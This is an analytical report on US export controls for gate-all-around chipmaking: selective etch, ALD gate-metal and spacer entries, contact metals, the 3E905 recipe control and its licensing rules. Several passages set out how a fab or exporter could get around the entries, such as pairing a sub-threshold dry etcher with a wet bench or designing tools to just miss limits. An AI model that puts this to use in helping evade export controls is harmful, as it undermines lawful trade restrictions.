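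The cyclic method resembles atomic-layer etching, in which one step changes a very thin surface layer and the next removes only that layer. Sun and colleagues first used an oxygen plasma to form a thin oxide on every surface, then etched with fluorine atoms from nitrogen trifluoride. The oxide on silicon resisted the fluorine better than the oxide on silicon-germanium, possibly because germanium binds oxygen less strongly. The slowest recipe removed 0.98 nm per cycle, or about seven layers of atoms. This was coarser than true atomic-layer etching but slow enough for the group to set the recess depth by counting cycles.

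That recipe had a selectivity of 25.7 on plain films but only 11.1 in a real stack after five cycles, when the recess was about 5 nm deep and the silicon had lost 0.44 nm per side. After eight cycles of the same recipe, the recess was 8.8 nm deep but the silicon loss was only 0.45 nm, so the selectivity rose to 19.6. Faster recipes also removed about 0.5 nm of silicon. The group attributes this loss to a thin mixed layer that forms at each boundary during growth, which the etch removes along with the silicon-germanium.

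Raising an etch's selectivity against silicon can lower its selectivity against other materials. When the group increased the flow of nitrogen trifluoride, the etch became more selective against silicon but less selective against silicon nitride, a common material for inner spacers. Increasing the plasma power and reducing the argon then improved both selectivities. The group chose the slow recipe for the recess and the most selective one for the release, and ran both in the same chamber.

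### What "largest" selectivity means

3B001.c.1.a, the main entry for these tools, covers equipment designed or modified for isotropic dry etching whose largest silicon-germanium-to-silicon selectivity is 100:1 or more. Under a note in the eCFR text, selectivity is measured at a germanium concentration of 30 percent or more. Under another note, the entry includes both cyclic and continuous etching, so a tool can fall under it whether it uses a remote plasma or a reactive gas.

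"Largest" presumably means the best result the tool can achieve, whatever recipe the buyer intends to run. If the entry depended on the buyer's stated recipe, a buyer could declare a slow one and switch after delivery. In the Fudan chamber, switching from the recess recipe to the release recipe required changing only the gas flow and power, and it raised the removal rate from about 1 nm to about 11 nm per cycle.

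But the notes do not define "largest", and this leaves several doubts:

- **Recipe and chemistry.** The maker can test only the recipes it knows. A customer may later find a gas mixture that takes the same chamber from 80:1 to 120:1. The wording does not settle whether the tool met the description when the maker shipped it.
- **Film.** The note sets a minimum germanium content but no maximum. More germanium usually makes the etch more selective, so a tool that reaches 80:1 at 30 percent could pass 100:1 at 40 percent. The note gives the formula for exactly 30 percent, which suggests that BIS had that film in mind.
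- **Test structure.** The note does not specify whether the measurement is on a plain film or in a stack. With a fixed loss of 0.5 nm, an etch in a stack would have to travel 50 nm before its measured selectivity reached 100. For a 5 nm recess, 100:1 would mean losing no more than 0.05 nm of silicon, well under one layer of atoms.

The chlorine trifluoride process has a published selectivity of 87:1, which is below the 100:1 threshold, but the test layers had too little germanium for the result to count under the note. At 30 percent germanium, the same equipment might well exceed the threshold. An exporter would have to test it again to find out, but a careless exporter could cite the published figure as evidence that the equipment falls below the threshold.

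There is also no abrupt physical change at 100:1. Halving the selectivity doubles the silicon loss, which is a serious problem, but a fab could make up for some of it with thicker sheets, a smaller range of widths or a more uniform etch. BIS does not say why it chose the number in its explanation of the entry.

Selectivity is an even weaker guide to which tools suit the recess, because depth control matters more there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) justified the etch controls partly by the tools' ability to remove single layers of atoms without damaging others. However, c.1.a has no test for precision, so it covers a crude etcher with a selectivity of 100:1 but not a precise one that never exceeds 30:1. The precise etcher could make good recesses, though the fab would still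 need another way to release the channels.

### The anisotropic etch entry

Anisotropic etchers, which cut mainly downward and so cannot release a channel, have a separate entry. 3B001.c.1.c covers dry tools of this kind that have all three of these features:

- At least one radio-frequency power source with a pulsed output. Pulsing the plasma lets electric charge drain from the wafer and gives the operator more control over how hard the ions hit.
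- At least one gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds. The tool can then alternate quickly between a gas that coats or alters the surface and one that removes material.
- A chuck, the plate that holds the wafer, with 20 or more heating zones that the operator can control separately. Etch rates depend on temperature, so the zones can even out differences across the wafer.

An inspector can check these features against a specification sheet, which is much easier than measuring selectivity, but a toolmaker can design around them, for instance by fitting 19 zones. BIS has a second entry, 3B993.c.3, for tools that just miss the first one. It covers pulsed etchers with valves that switch in under 500 milliseconds and chucks with at least 10 zones, so a tool with 19 zones is still controlled, though with looser license requirements.

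None of the three features is specific to GAA transistors. BIS listed uses in the fins and dummy gates of FinFETs, in self-aligned contacts, in the most closely spaced vertical connections and in multi-patterning, which builds up a dense pattern from several exposures. Fabs without EUV lithography depend on multi-patterning for their finest structures.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted an earlier control on anisotropic etchers in 2015, after SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment makers, argued that China could supply enough comparable plasma etchers to make the control ineffective (Federal Register, 2015). When BIS added the current entries in 2023, it wrote that the "atomically precise" tools they describe were available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which China has not joined. The case for the current entries therefore depends on how far behind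 Chinese toolmakers remain.

### Whether wet etching is a way round

A separate entry, 3B001.c.2, covers equipment that is designed for wet chemical processing and has a largest selectivity of 100:1 or more, under the same germanium condition as the dry entry.

The September 2024 worldwide license requirement for dry etchers does not cover these wet tools, which generally need a license only for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that "isotropic dry etching is required for lateral etching." This reasoning leaves out wet etching, which Sun and colleagues list as one of two fully isotropic methods, alongside remote plasma. *Gate-All-Around Selective Etches* (Oniki and Holsteyns, 2019) discusses both wet and dry etches for GAA production, including the recess and the release. BIS developed the 2024 rule in talks with partner governments,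 so the omission may reflect what those governments were willing to control.

The omission has a limited legal effect. A US company generally needs no license to ship a c.2 wet tool to Malaysia, for example, whereas a c.1.a tool would need a license or an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore loses the chance to vet the first buyer. Sending the c.2 tool on from Malaysia to China still requires a license, because American goods remain under US export rules wherever they are. Since December 2024, BIS has also applied a foreign direct product rule to all etch entries in 3B001.c, including c.2, for tools bound for China, subject to exclusions for listed countries.

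A bigger weakness is that the selectivity of a wet etch comes mostly from the liquid. The developers of the commercial formula tested it in a beaker and found that stirring did not change the etch rate, which they expected to help with uniform etching in 300 mm tools that spin the wafer. *SiGe Selective Etching to Enable Bottom and Middle Dielectric Isolations* also reports no apparent loss of silicon nitride or silicon dioxide.

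It is therefore hard to say what selectivity an empty wet bench has. If "largest" means the best result with any available liquid, c.2 could cover almost every wet tool that can handle the formula, including tools that fabs use for older chips. If it means the result with the process the maker designed the tool for, an ordinary wet bench falls outside the entry, even though the buyer can add the liquid later. BIS probably meant something closer to the second reading. In 2023 it described wet processing as having many uses, from cleaning to electroplating, and wrote that it controlled "this particular equipment" for its high selectivity.

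3B001 covers equipment and its specially designed parts, not etching liquids or gases. Other entries may cover some of these chemicals for other reasons; chlorine trifluoride, for example, is also used to process nuclear fuel. The node-based license requirement also covers chemicals for chipmaking at a Chinese site that produces advanced-node chips. That requirement would not apply to liquid from a supplier outside US jurisdiction, and it might not apply to liquid for a development site with no advanced-node production.

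### Whether wet-etched sheets survive drying

As a wet-etched wafer dries, surface tension can pull neighboring sheets together, and they may stay stuck. Sun and colleagues cite this as a reason wet etching is difficult to use for the release.

The risk depends heavily on the length of the sheet between its supports. Water in a 10 nm gap pulls the surfaces together with a pressure of about 14 megapascals, roughly 140 times that of the atmosphere. For a sheet held at both ends, with liquid on one side only, the standard beam formula gives

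δ = P × L⁴ / (32 × E × t³)

where δ is how far the middle bends, P is the pressure, L is the free length, t is the thickness and E is the stiffness of silicon, about 170 gigapascals. A 5 nm sheet with a free length of 20 nm bends less than 0.01 nm. At 100 nm it bends about 2 nm, and at 150 nm the formula gives 11 nm, enough to close the gap.

The estimate leaves out strain in the sheets and the attraction between surfaces that are already very close. Still, it suggests that wet release is more practical for the short gates in dense logic than for the longer gates elsewhere on a chip, such as those in input and output circuits. Length can also cause trouble in dry etching. In the chlorine trifluoride experiment, some sheets stuck together although the release used no liquid, and the researchers pointed out that their test lines, about 100 nm long, were longer than real gates.

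Toolmakers can reduce the pull by treating the surfaces so that liquid clings to them less. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry, 3B001.p.2, for single-wafer wet cleaning tools with "surface modification drying", and the eCFR license table for August 2026 still lists p.2. A fab might therefore need a license for the dryer even if it released its channels in an ordinary bench.

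The most plausible way around the etch entries is to combine dry and wet etching. A fab could make the recess, where a wet etch leaves a poor shape, with a slow, precise dry etcher whose selectivity is below 100:1. It could then do the release with a highly selective liquid in an ordinary wet bench. Under the narrower reading of c.2, neither tool would meet the process-step descriptions, although both could still need a license for an advanced fab. The fab would also have to make the process repeatable over thousands of wafers. *Selective Sige Vapor Etching Using Br2 in View of Nanosheet Devices*, on a related etch that uses bromine vapor, warns that even small errors in adjustment can lead to process variation and yield loss. Research or small production runs could tolerate more variation and yield loss than high-volume production of AI processors could.

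## Depositing spacers, gate metal and contacts in narrow gaps

After the release etch, the fab has to coat every face of the nanosheets with insulator and metal through gaps of about 10 nm. It also deposits material in similarly tight spaces before the release, when it fills notches to form the inner spacers, and at the end, when it fills the contact holes.

Most of the US controls on tools for these steps are in 3B001.d of the control list, which had 16 entries in October 2023 and 18 after December 2024. Only one, d.8, concerns gate metal, and most of the rest concern contacts, wiring and memory.

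### Coating surfaces that are out of sight

Sputtering, an older way of depositing metal, knocks atoms off a solid target in a near-vacuum. The atoms fly to the wafer in nearly straight lines, so the top sheet shields everything below it and the undersides get almost no metal.

Chemical vapor deposition (CVD) uses gases that can flow around a sheet and react on its hot surface. But a molecule that enters a 10 nm gap soon hits a wall, and if it reacts at first contact, it doesn't get far inside. The film then grows fastest at the edges of the sheets and can seal the gap before the middle is properly coated.

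Atomic layer deposition (ALD) avoids this by splitting the reaction into two halves, each of which stops by itself. One cycle for hafnium oxide, a common gate insulator, can go as follows:

1. The tool lets in hafnium tetrachloride. Its molecules react with hydroxyl groups (oxygen bonded to hydrogen) on the surface until they have used up all those they can reach.
2. Inert gas sweeps out the leftover molecules and the hydrogen chloride that the reaction released.
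3. The tool lets in water vapor, which replaces the remaining chlorine with new hydroxyl groups.
4. Inert gas clears the chamber again, and the surface is ready for more hafnium.

Each cycle adds 0.1 nm or less, so the operator sets the film's thickness by counting cycles. Once a surface has reacted, it takes up no more gas, and the remaining molecules bounce deeper into the gap. If the gas pulse is long enough, the film grows as thick in the middle of an underside as at the edge.

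The Bureau of Industry and Security said ALD matters for three-dimensional chips because of this self-limiting growth. Its examples in 2023 were FinFET and GAA logic and two kinds of memory, DRAM for a computer's working data and NAND for storage. The use of ALD, like that of silicon-germanium epitaxy, therefore doesn't show that a fab is making GAA transistors.

ALD is slow, and if the tool cuts the purge short, the two gases meet and react as they would in CVD. ALD also works less well for some materials. Titanium-aluminum carbide, the gate metal in d.8, is difficult to deposit this way because the aluminum compound can break down on a hot surface even where no reaction sites remain. The film's thickness then depends on temperature as well as on the number of cycles.

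### How much room is left for metal

Two insulating layers go onto each sheet before the metal. The first, the interfacial oxide, is a very thin film of silicon dioxide that gives the silicon a clean electrical boundary. The second is a high-k dielectric, usually based on hafnium oxide. Its permittivity is roughly five times that of silicon dioxide, so it can be thicker and leak less than a silicon dioxide layer that gives the gate the same control.

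If g is the gap between two sheets, the space left for metal is

m = g − 2 × (t_i + t_h)

where t_i and t_h are the thicknesses of the interfacial oxide and the high-k layer. Reasonable values for modern logic are 0.6 to 1.0 nm for the oxide and 1.5 to 2.0 nm for the high-k layer.

| Gap between sheets | Thin insulators (0.6 + 1.5 nm) | Medium (0.8 + 1.7 nm) | Thick (1.0 + 2.0 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
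| 8 nm | 3.8 nm left | 3.0 nm left | 2.0 nm left |
| 10 nm | 5.8 nm left | 5.0 nm left | 4.0 nm left |
| 12 nm | 7.8 nm left | 7.0 nm left | 6.0 nm left |

Metal grows from both faces, so the medium case with a 10 nm gap leaves room for only 2.5 nm of metal on each face. The true figure is slightly higher because the interfacial oxide forms partly from the sheet's silicon and the release etch has already thinned the sheets a little.

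A FinFET gate could use 1 nm of titanium nitride, 3 nm of titanium-aluminum carbide and another 1 nm of titanium nitride. That is 5 nm per face, twice what the nanosheet gap can hold. A fab could widen the gap by growing thicker sacrificial layers, but thicker layers store more strain and make the stack taller.

### When the gap closes too early

A metal's work function is the energy needed to remove an electron from it, measured in electronvolts (eV). In an n-type transistor, where electrons carry the current, raising the gate's work function by 0.1 eV raises the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, by 0.1 volts. An n-type transistor works best with a gate work function near 4.1 eV, while a p-type transistor needs one closer to 5.1 eV.

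If a first layer of titanium nitride completely fills the gap between the sheets, the titanium-aluminum carbide that follows can coat only the outside of the stack. The inner faces of the sheets then have a different gate metal from the outer edges, so parts of the same transistor switch on at different voltages. Even a small mismatch matters because leakage rises steeply as the threshold voltage falls.

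Early closure also makes it hard to give n-type and p-type transistors different metals. A fab normally coats both types with the same metal and then etches it off one of them. The etch can attack a 2 nm film over its whole surface while the gap is open, but once the gap has closed, it has to work in from the edges, as the release etch does. This takes longer, so the etch can spread under the mask and reach metal on a neighboring transistor.

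Chip designers want several threshold voltages on one chip, low ones for speed and high ones to reduce leakage. FinFET makers can get them by varying the thickness of the gate metal, but the gap between nanosheets has little room for this, so the alternative is a dipole layer.

To make one, the fab deposits a very thin film of lanthanum oxide on the high-k layer, removes it from the transistors that don't need it, and heats the wafer. Some lanthanum moves down to the boundary with the interfacial oxide, where it leaves positive and negative charge a fraction of a nanometer apart. The fab then strips off the remaining lanthanum oxide, so the dipole takes up almost none of the gap. The change in voltage is

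ΔV = σ × d / ε

where σ is the charge per unit area on each side, d is the distance between the charges and ε is the permittivity of the material there. With a separation of 0.2 nm in a material like silicon dioxide, a shift of 0.2 volts takes only about one pair of elementary charges per 5 square nanometers. Lanthanum makes n-type transistors easier to switch on, and aluminum oxide can do the same for p-type ones.

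### The entry for gate metal

3B001.d.8 covers equipment designed for ALD of work-function metal. The tool must meet all of these conditions:

- It has more than one metal source, one of them designed for an aluminum precursor, the compound that carries aluminum into the chamber.
- It has a precursor vessel designed and enabled to operate above 30 °C.
- Its design is for depositing titanium-aluminum carbide.
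- The deposited metal enables a work function above 4.0 eV.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled these tools in October 2022, made the description more specific a year later and did not change it in December 2024. Its 2023 explanation lists d.8 among tools for the barrier, liner, seed and cap layers of a chip's wiring. That explanation doesn't fit work-function metal, which is in the gate, and BIS did not offer one based on gate-all-around transistors.

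The work-function condition excludes very little, because nearly every useful gate metal, including titanium nitride, is above 4.0 eV. Chipmakers use titanium-aluminum carbide to get a low work function for n-type transistors, so an upper limit would have picked out the better tools. As written, the condition does not distinguish a tool that makes a mediocre film at 4.6 eV from one that makes a good film at 4.2 eV.

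The vessel condition is also easy to meet. Triethylaluminum, a common aluminum source, barely evaporates at room temperature, so it needs heating. Trimethylaluminum evaporates readily without heating, but switching to it would not necessarily avoid the entry. The text does not specify which vessel has to run above 30 °C, so a heated vessel for another metal would apparently be enough.

In practice, the choice of titanium-aluminum carbide does most of the work. Several other ways of setting the threshold fall outside d.8:

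- **Titanium nitride alone.** This is a standard choice for p-type transistors and needs only one metal source.
- **Other aluminum compounds.** Titanium-aluminum nitride is one possibility, and carbides that combine aluminum with tantalum or niobium are others.
- **Dipole layers.** Lanthanum oxide and aluminum oxide are insulators, and no entry in 3B001.d mentions lanthanum.

A fab without titanium-aluminum carbide could try to make n-type transistors from titanium nitride and a lanthanum dipole. Titanium nitride often has a work function of about 4.6 or 4.7 eV, so the dipole would have to provide a shift of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 volts for a low threshold, which is a lot to get without damaging the insulator. With a smaller shift, the transistor would still work, but it would have a higher threshold and be slower at low voltage. This would matter for AI processors, which run at low voltage to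 limit heat. d.8 therefore makes good n-type transistors harder to build but does not block GAA production outright.

The word "designed" leaves another gap in the control. A chamber with titanium and aluminum sources can also deposit titanium nitride and aluminum oxide, so a maker could sell it for those films and the buyer might later develop a carbide recipe on it. BIS chose "designed" over "capable of" in several neighboring entries because the broader phrase could catch tools for older chips. The narrower wording avoids restricting those tools, but it makes coverage depend on the maker's stated purpose, as it does for epitaxy tools.

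It is also unclear whether d.8 covers a tool that arrives without its aluminum source. For d.18, a newer entry on molybdenum and ruthenium, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a note that the metal precursor may come from elsewhere in the fab, but d.8 has no such note.

Chipmakers already use ALD titanium-aluminum carbide in FinFETs, whose gates also have steep walls to coat. Sputtered metal was adequate for planar transistors. Therefore, d.8 is a reasonable marker of non-planar logic, but it does not distinguish GAA from FinFET.

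### No entry for the hafnium gate insulator

The October 2023 list has no entry for hafnium oxide or any other gate dielectric, although a GAA transistor needs an even coat of dielectric on every sheet. BIS did not explain the omission. One likely reason is that an entry based on the material alone would have affected many older fabs. Intel introduced hafnium-based gate dielectrics in 2007, at its 45 nm node, and other manufacturers adopted them for planar chips that are still in production.

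In December 2024 BIS added two entries for high-k insulators, but both are for the capacitors that store data in DRAM. 3B001.d.19 requires a dielectric constant above 40 in features with a depth-to-width ratio above 200, while 3B993.d.4 requires a constant above 35 and a ratio above 50. Hafnium oxide in a logic gate has a constant of around 20, well below both thresholds.

The two entries also require liquid injection of more than two metal precursors, whereas plain hafnium oxide needs only one. BIS described these materials as requiring two metal precursors, which does not match "more than two" in the legal text. A DRAM tool with exactly two would fit BIS's description but would not meet the requirement in the entries.

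BIS does not appear to have filled the hafnium gap since then. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, mentions no new deposition entry through June 2026. The National Law Review lists none among the main changes in the November 2026 rule. Neither account covers every amendment, but both are consistent with ChinaTalk, which dates the last substantive equipment update to December 2024.

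Some hafnium tools are controlled because of their design. 3B001.d.9 covers spatial ALD tools, which move the wafer between zones of different gases instead of replacing one gas with another around it. To be covered, a tool must have a rotating wafer platform and a plasma feature, such as a plasma source or a shield that confines the plasma. The entry does not specify a film, so it would cover a hafnium oxide tool with that design. A conventional ALD tool for hafnium oxide probably falls under the general CVD entry in 3B991, which leaves only the node-based control.

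BIS could have written a narrower entry based on the structure's shape, for example one covering ALD tools designed to coat a horizontal cavity of a given height and depth with a film of a given evenness. This would be harder to verify than the number of metal sources, but it would reflect the difficulty that GAA adds much more closely.

### Whether the silicon-carbon entries cover inner spacers

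BIS did write shape into its entries for films containing silicon and carbon, which could serve as inner spacers.

To form the spacers, the fab coats the whole structure until the film fills the notches left by the recess etch. A notch 10 nm high closes once 5 nm of film has grown on each of its upper and lower walls. The fab then etches the film off everywhere else. The notches shelter the film inside them, but a seam down the middle of that film can let the etchant in and weaken the spacer.

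The film's dielectric constant, k, determines how much capacitance the spacer adds. Silicon nitride has a k of about 7. For the same shape, a film with a k of 5.3 adds 24 percent less capacitance than silicon nitride, and one with a k of 4.4 adds 37 percent less.

In 2023, BIS had two entries for such films, d.14 and d.16. In December 2024, it tightened d.14 and moved that entry's older limits, along with all of d.16, to the less restrictive 3B993.

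| Condition | d.14 in 2023, now 3B993.d.1 | d.14 since December 2024 | d.16 in 2023, now 3B993.d.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Radicals made away from the wafer | Radicals made away from the wafer | Furnace holding a vertical stack of wafers at 400 to 650 °C |
| Dielectric constant | Below 5.3 | Below 4.4 | Below 5.3 |
| Width of opening | Below 70 nm | Below 35 nm | Below 70 nm |
| Depth relative to width | Above 5:1 | Above 5:1 | Above 5:1 |
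| Distance from one feature to the next | Below 100 nm | Below 45 nm | Below 100 nm |

Radicals are atoms or molecular fragments with an unpaired electron, which makes them reactive, and they do not cause the ion damage that a direct plasma does. The furnace entry also requires at least two vertical injectors that introduce the silicon source and propene, a carbon-bearing gas, separately from the nitrogen or oxygen source.

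The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not said that either entry is for inner spacers. It justified d.14 in 2023 by saying that the process gives the film "good cycle stability". When it moved the older limits a year later, it called the equipment node-agnostic and pointed to its established use in older fabs.

A notch 5 nm deep and 10 nm high has a depth-to-height ratio of 0.5:1, far below the 5:1 in the entries. But the film has to go down the trench between two dummy gates to reach the notches, and that trench could easily meet the threshold, since it might be 20 nm wide and more than 100 nm deep. FinFET makers also deposit spacers on the sides of tall gates, and DRAM has deep, closely spaced lines that need insulation. The entries can therefore cover a tool that makes inner spacers, but their wording fits spacer films in general.

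The current limit of 45 nm between features also leaves it unclear whether d.14 covers tools for GAA gates. Gates in today's GAA processes repeat roughly every 50 nm, just above the limit. A tool that works at 50 nm may also work at 44 nm, in which case d.14 could cover it regardless of which chip the buyer makes. But a supplier could design and document the tool for the wider spacing and argue that it belongs in 3B993.

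A fab could also avoid carbon by using ALD silicon nitride, which meets neither description and is already a common inner-spacer material. However, silicon nitride results in higher capacitance, which makes the transistor slower and increases the energy it uses each time it switches.

### Contact metals

The last deposition problem is connecting the finished transistor to the wiring. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that contacts and the lowest wires had become a bottleneck to transistor performance, which is why so many of the 3B001.d entries concern them.

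A narrow contact has high resistance partly because its lining takes up space and conducts less well than the metal inside it. Metals such as tungsten traditionally need this lining, called a barrier layer, to help them stick and to protect the surrounding material. In a round hole 12 nm wide, a 2 nm barrier leaves a metal core 8 nm wide, which fills 44 percent of the hole's cross-section. Filling the hole without a barrier more than doubles the metal's cross-section.

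Electrons also scatter off the walls of a narrow contact. In copper they would otherwise travel about 40 nm between collisions, so the walls of a contact 12 nm wide greatly increase the scattering. This distance between collisions is about 15 nm in tungsten, 11 nm in molybdenum and 7 nm in ruthenium, so these metals lose less of their conductivity as contacts shrink.

Three entries cover the main methods:

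- **d.7** covers tools designed for ALD of tungsten to fill an entire interconnect, or a channel less than 40 nm wide, with the wafer below 500 °C. "Channel" here appears to mean a trench to be filled, not the channel of a transistor.
- **d.12** covers selective growth of tungsten or molybdenum without a barrier. The metal grows on the exposed conductor at the bottom of the hole but not on the insulating walls, so it can fill the hole from the bottom up.
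- **d.13** covers deposition of ruthenium from an organometallic compound, one in which the metal is bound to carbon-based groups, with the wafer between 20 and 500 °C. The range is so wide that it excludes few practical processes.

New contact tools are hard to separate from old ones, as the revisions to these entries show. A commenter pointed out that the October 2022 wording on tungsten CVD covered a type of equipment in use since the 90 nm node, and BIS narrowed the entry to selective, bottom-up filling. BIS dropped another entry, for thin cobalt layers on copper or cobalt wiring, after learning that it also covered tools for 65 nm chips.

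In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the vacuum requirement from d.12, much as it did for epitaxy tools. It also added d.20, which covers sputtering that uses electromagnets to guide ions into holes at least three times as deep as they are wide. Directional deposition is useful there because material arriving from above can reach the bottom of a contact hole, though not the underside of a nanosheet.

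### Which chips the entries affect

None of the deposition entries is specific to GAA. The table groups all the deposition entries in force under 3B001.d by main use. BIS did not name a chip type for every entry, so some groupings are inferences from the material and feature shape.

| Purpose | Entries | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Work-function metal | d.8 | FinFET and GAA logic |
| Silicon-carbon insulating film | d.14 | FinFET and GAA logic, probably DRAM |
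| Cobalt and tungsten contacts, including layers that line or cap them | d.1 to d.4, d.7, d.10, d.20 | Advanced logic of both types, some memory; part of d.4 is for copper wiring |
| Barrier-free contacts and ruthenium | d.12, d.13 | Advanced logic of both types, some memory |
| ALD of molybdenum or ruthenium with a hydrogen-containing gas | d.18 | Advanced memory, possibly logic |
| Selective barriers and liners | d.6 | Wiring in advanced chips |
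| Insulation between wires | d.15, d.17 | Wiring in advanced logic |
| Capacitor insulator | d.19 | DRAM |
| Carbon masks more than 2 micrometers thick | d.5 | Deep etching, probably mostly for memory |
| Spatial ALD with plasma | d.9 | Any chip that uses the film |

A Chinese fab making 7 nm FinFETs would want many of the same tools as one developing nanosheets, and an exporter cannot use a tool's export control entry number to tell which kind of fab is buying it. The two fabs would differ in their recipes: how long each gas pulse lasts in a 10 nm gap, how thick the first metal can be before the gap closes, and how much lanthanum the anneal drives in.

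## Controls on process recipes, technical know-how and design software

A process recipe is the list of settings for one fabrication step: the gases and their flow rates, the pressure, the temperature, the plasma power and the duration of each part of the step. A GAA process needs hundreds of recipes, and the same machine can do very different work depending on which recipe it runs. For example, the Fudan University group ran its recess etch and its release etch in the same chamber.

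Since September 2024 the United States has controlled GAA recipes directly, through an entry for technical know-how. An older entry covers some of the software for designing GAA chips.

### Why owning the tools is not enough

Finding a good recipe takes a lot of trial and error. If an etch has six settings and engineers want to try five values of each, there are 15,625 combinations, which would take 625 days to test at 25 wafers a day. In practice, engineers use models and experience to test far fewer. A fab that obtains a working recipe from someone else skips most of this search, but it still has to adjust the settings because no two chambers behave quite alike.

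A recipe that works by itself can also fail in the full process, so engineers have to adjust the steps to work together, which they call process integration. In the Fudan release experiments, heating the samples beforehand slowed the etch and left more silicon-germanium under the sheets, although the etcher was working normally. To clear the residue, engineers would have to etch for longer, which would also remove silicon, or reduce the heat, which could disrupt whichever earlier step needed it.

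Small failures also add up over a long process. If each of N steps independently spoils a fraction p of the chips, the yield is

Y = (1 − p)^N

With 500 steps, a loss of 0.01 percent per step gives a yield of 95 percent, a loss of 0.1 percent gives 61 percent, and a loss of 1 percent gives less than 1 percent. The formula leaves out interactions like the one in the Fudan experiment, which are harder to trace because each step looks fine when engineers test it alone.

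### What ECCN 3E905 covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 3E905 for "technology" to develop or produce chips with GAA transistors. It expected these chips to be more efficient and to tolerate radiation better, which would help both AI and military systems. A note to the entry includes process recipes in this technology and defines one as "a set of conditions and parameters for a particular process step". Exporting the recipe for even one step therefore triggers the control.

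Unlike the tool entries, 3E905 specifies the transistor and has no numerical threshold. A toolmaker can design an etcher with a selectivity just below the 100:1 threshold, but a release recipe that is made slightly worse is still covered by 3E905.

However, the entry depends on the definition of a GAA transistor. In 2022, BIS defined this as a device with one or more channels and a common gate that surrounds all of them. A proposed variant called the forksheet has an insulating wall against one edge of each sheet, so its gate covers only three sides of the sheet. Making a forksheet requires much the same sacrificial layers and release etch as making a GAA transistor, but an exporter could argue that its gate does not surround the channel.

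BIS excluded chip layouts, design software and other know-how for producing layouts. It also excluded vertical GAA transistors because it had never intended to cover 3D NAND memory, whose channels run vertically through gates that wrap around them. But the exclusion gives 3D NAND only as an example, so it would apparently also exempt logic transistors with vertical channels, which so far exist mainly in research.

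Most process design kits are exempt too. A foundry gives these kits to its customers so that they can design chips that suit its process. The kits describe how the transistors behave rather than how to make them. A kit loses the exemption if it includes libraries for certain chips that the United States already controls.

The exemption for tool qualification and maintenance may matter more to a Chinese fab. After installing an etcher, a toolmaker typically runs test wafers to show that the machine meets the specifications in the contract. If those include a 5 nm recess with a square end, the recipe that passes the test could be close to a production recipe. BIS did not define qualification in the rule, so it is unclear how much process help a supplier can give under the exemption. The tool may still need a license, so the exemption matters most for tools that fall outside the equipment entries.

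US export rules also generally do not apply to published information. Anyone can use the settings that research groups publish in journals, although companies rarely publish their production recipes.

### Recipes that FinFETs share

Entry 3E905 covers only technology that is "required" for GAA transistors. Under US export rules, this means the know-how peculiarly responsible for the controlled feature. The entry therefore covers a channel release recipe but not a recipe for cleaning bare wafers, even if a GAA fab uses it.

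A note from BIS makes the test less clear. It limits the entry to process technology "exclusively for" developing or producing GAA structures at a wafer production facility. If "exclusively" refers to the recipe's uses, an exporter could escape the entry by showing that the recipe also works for FinFETs. It may instead mean only that the entry covers process know-how and not chip design. This second reading is more likely because the rest of the note is about layouts and design software. Under it, working for FinFETs would not by itself exempt a recipe.

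The table applies the "required" test to the main steps. The last column is an inference from the wording, since BIS did not classify individual recipes.

| Recipe | Use in FinFETs | Probable status under 3E905 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack growth, recess, inner spacers, channel release | None | Covered |
| Gate insulator and metal | Same materials on fins | Covered if tuned for the gaps between sheets |
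| Source and drain growth | Similar, but on a continuous fin | Arguable; stronger case if tuned to join separate sheet edges |
| Dummy gate patterning and removal | Nearly the same | Probably not covered |
| Contacts | Nearly the same | Probably not covered |

The items in the middle of the table are the hardest to classify. An ALD recipe with unusually long gas pulses could be for the underside of a nanosheet or for a deep FinFET trench, and the settings alone would not show which, though test results and correspondence might. A complete set of recipes in order would clearly identify a gate-all-around process, because no FinFET process grows sacrificial layers and then etches them out.

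Enforcement is difficult even when the classification is clear. A recipe is a small file that an engineer can email or memorize, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. BIS relies partly on companies' interest in secrecy, noting that they already limit access, vet employees and use nondisclosure agreements. That interest protects recipes from competitors, but it is weaker when the owner wants to share them, for example with a paying partner or a customer that needs help with a tool.

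### Who needs a license

Exporting 3E905 technology to any country requires a license unless an exception or general license applies, and BIS presumes denial for China. The regulation applies a presumption of approval to country groups A:1, A:5 and A:6, although the rule's introduction mentions only A:1. The difference affects Taiwan, which is in A:6 but not A:1.

A worldwide license requirement could have interrupted projects between American companies and allied chipmakers. BIS therefore included a general license in General Order No. 6, which authorizes a class of transactions without individual applications. The license allows exports of GAA technology to users in groups A:5 and A:6 if the development or production work began on or before September 6, 2024. IBM's work with Rapidus in Japan, announced in 2022, is the kind of project it protects. A similar project that began after that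 date would need an individual license or another exception, such as the one for countries with matching controls.

The general license does not override restrictions on Entity List companies. Companies that use the license must report each year what technology they sent, who took part in the collaboration and what the technology was for.

### Foreign employees

Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For GAA know-how, it exempted most foreign employees from the license requirement, but not those from countries in groups D:1 and D:5, which include China.

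General Order No. 6 makes an exception for employees and contractors from those countries who already had their jobs on September 6, 2024. They can receive GAA technology, including later versions of it, without an individual license. A Chinese engineer hired the next month would need a license, and the application would probably face a presumption of denial. US permanent residents do not need a license, because the deemed-export rules do not treat them as foreign persons.

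The first reports on this group were due on November 5, 2024, and later ones are due by February 1 for the previous calendar year. An employer must also tell BIS within 30 days when one of these employees leaves. That report includes the person's name and, if known, whether they are moving to a D:1 or D:5 country or to another US employer. BIS therefore usually learns of a departure after the engineer has left with knowledge of the process.

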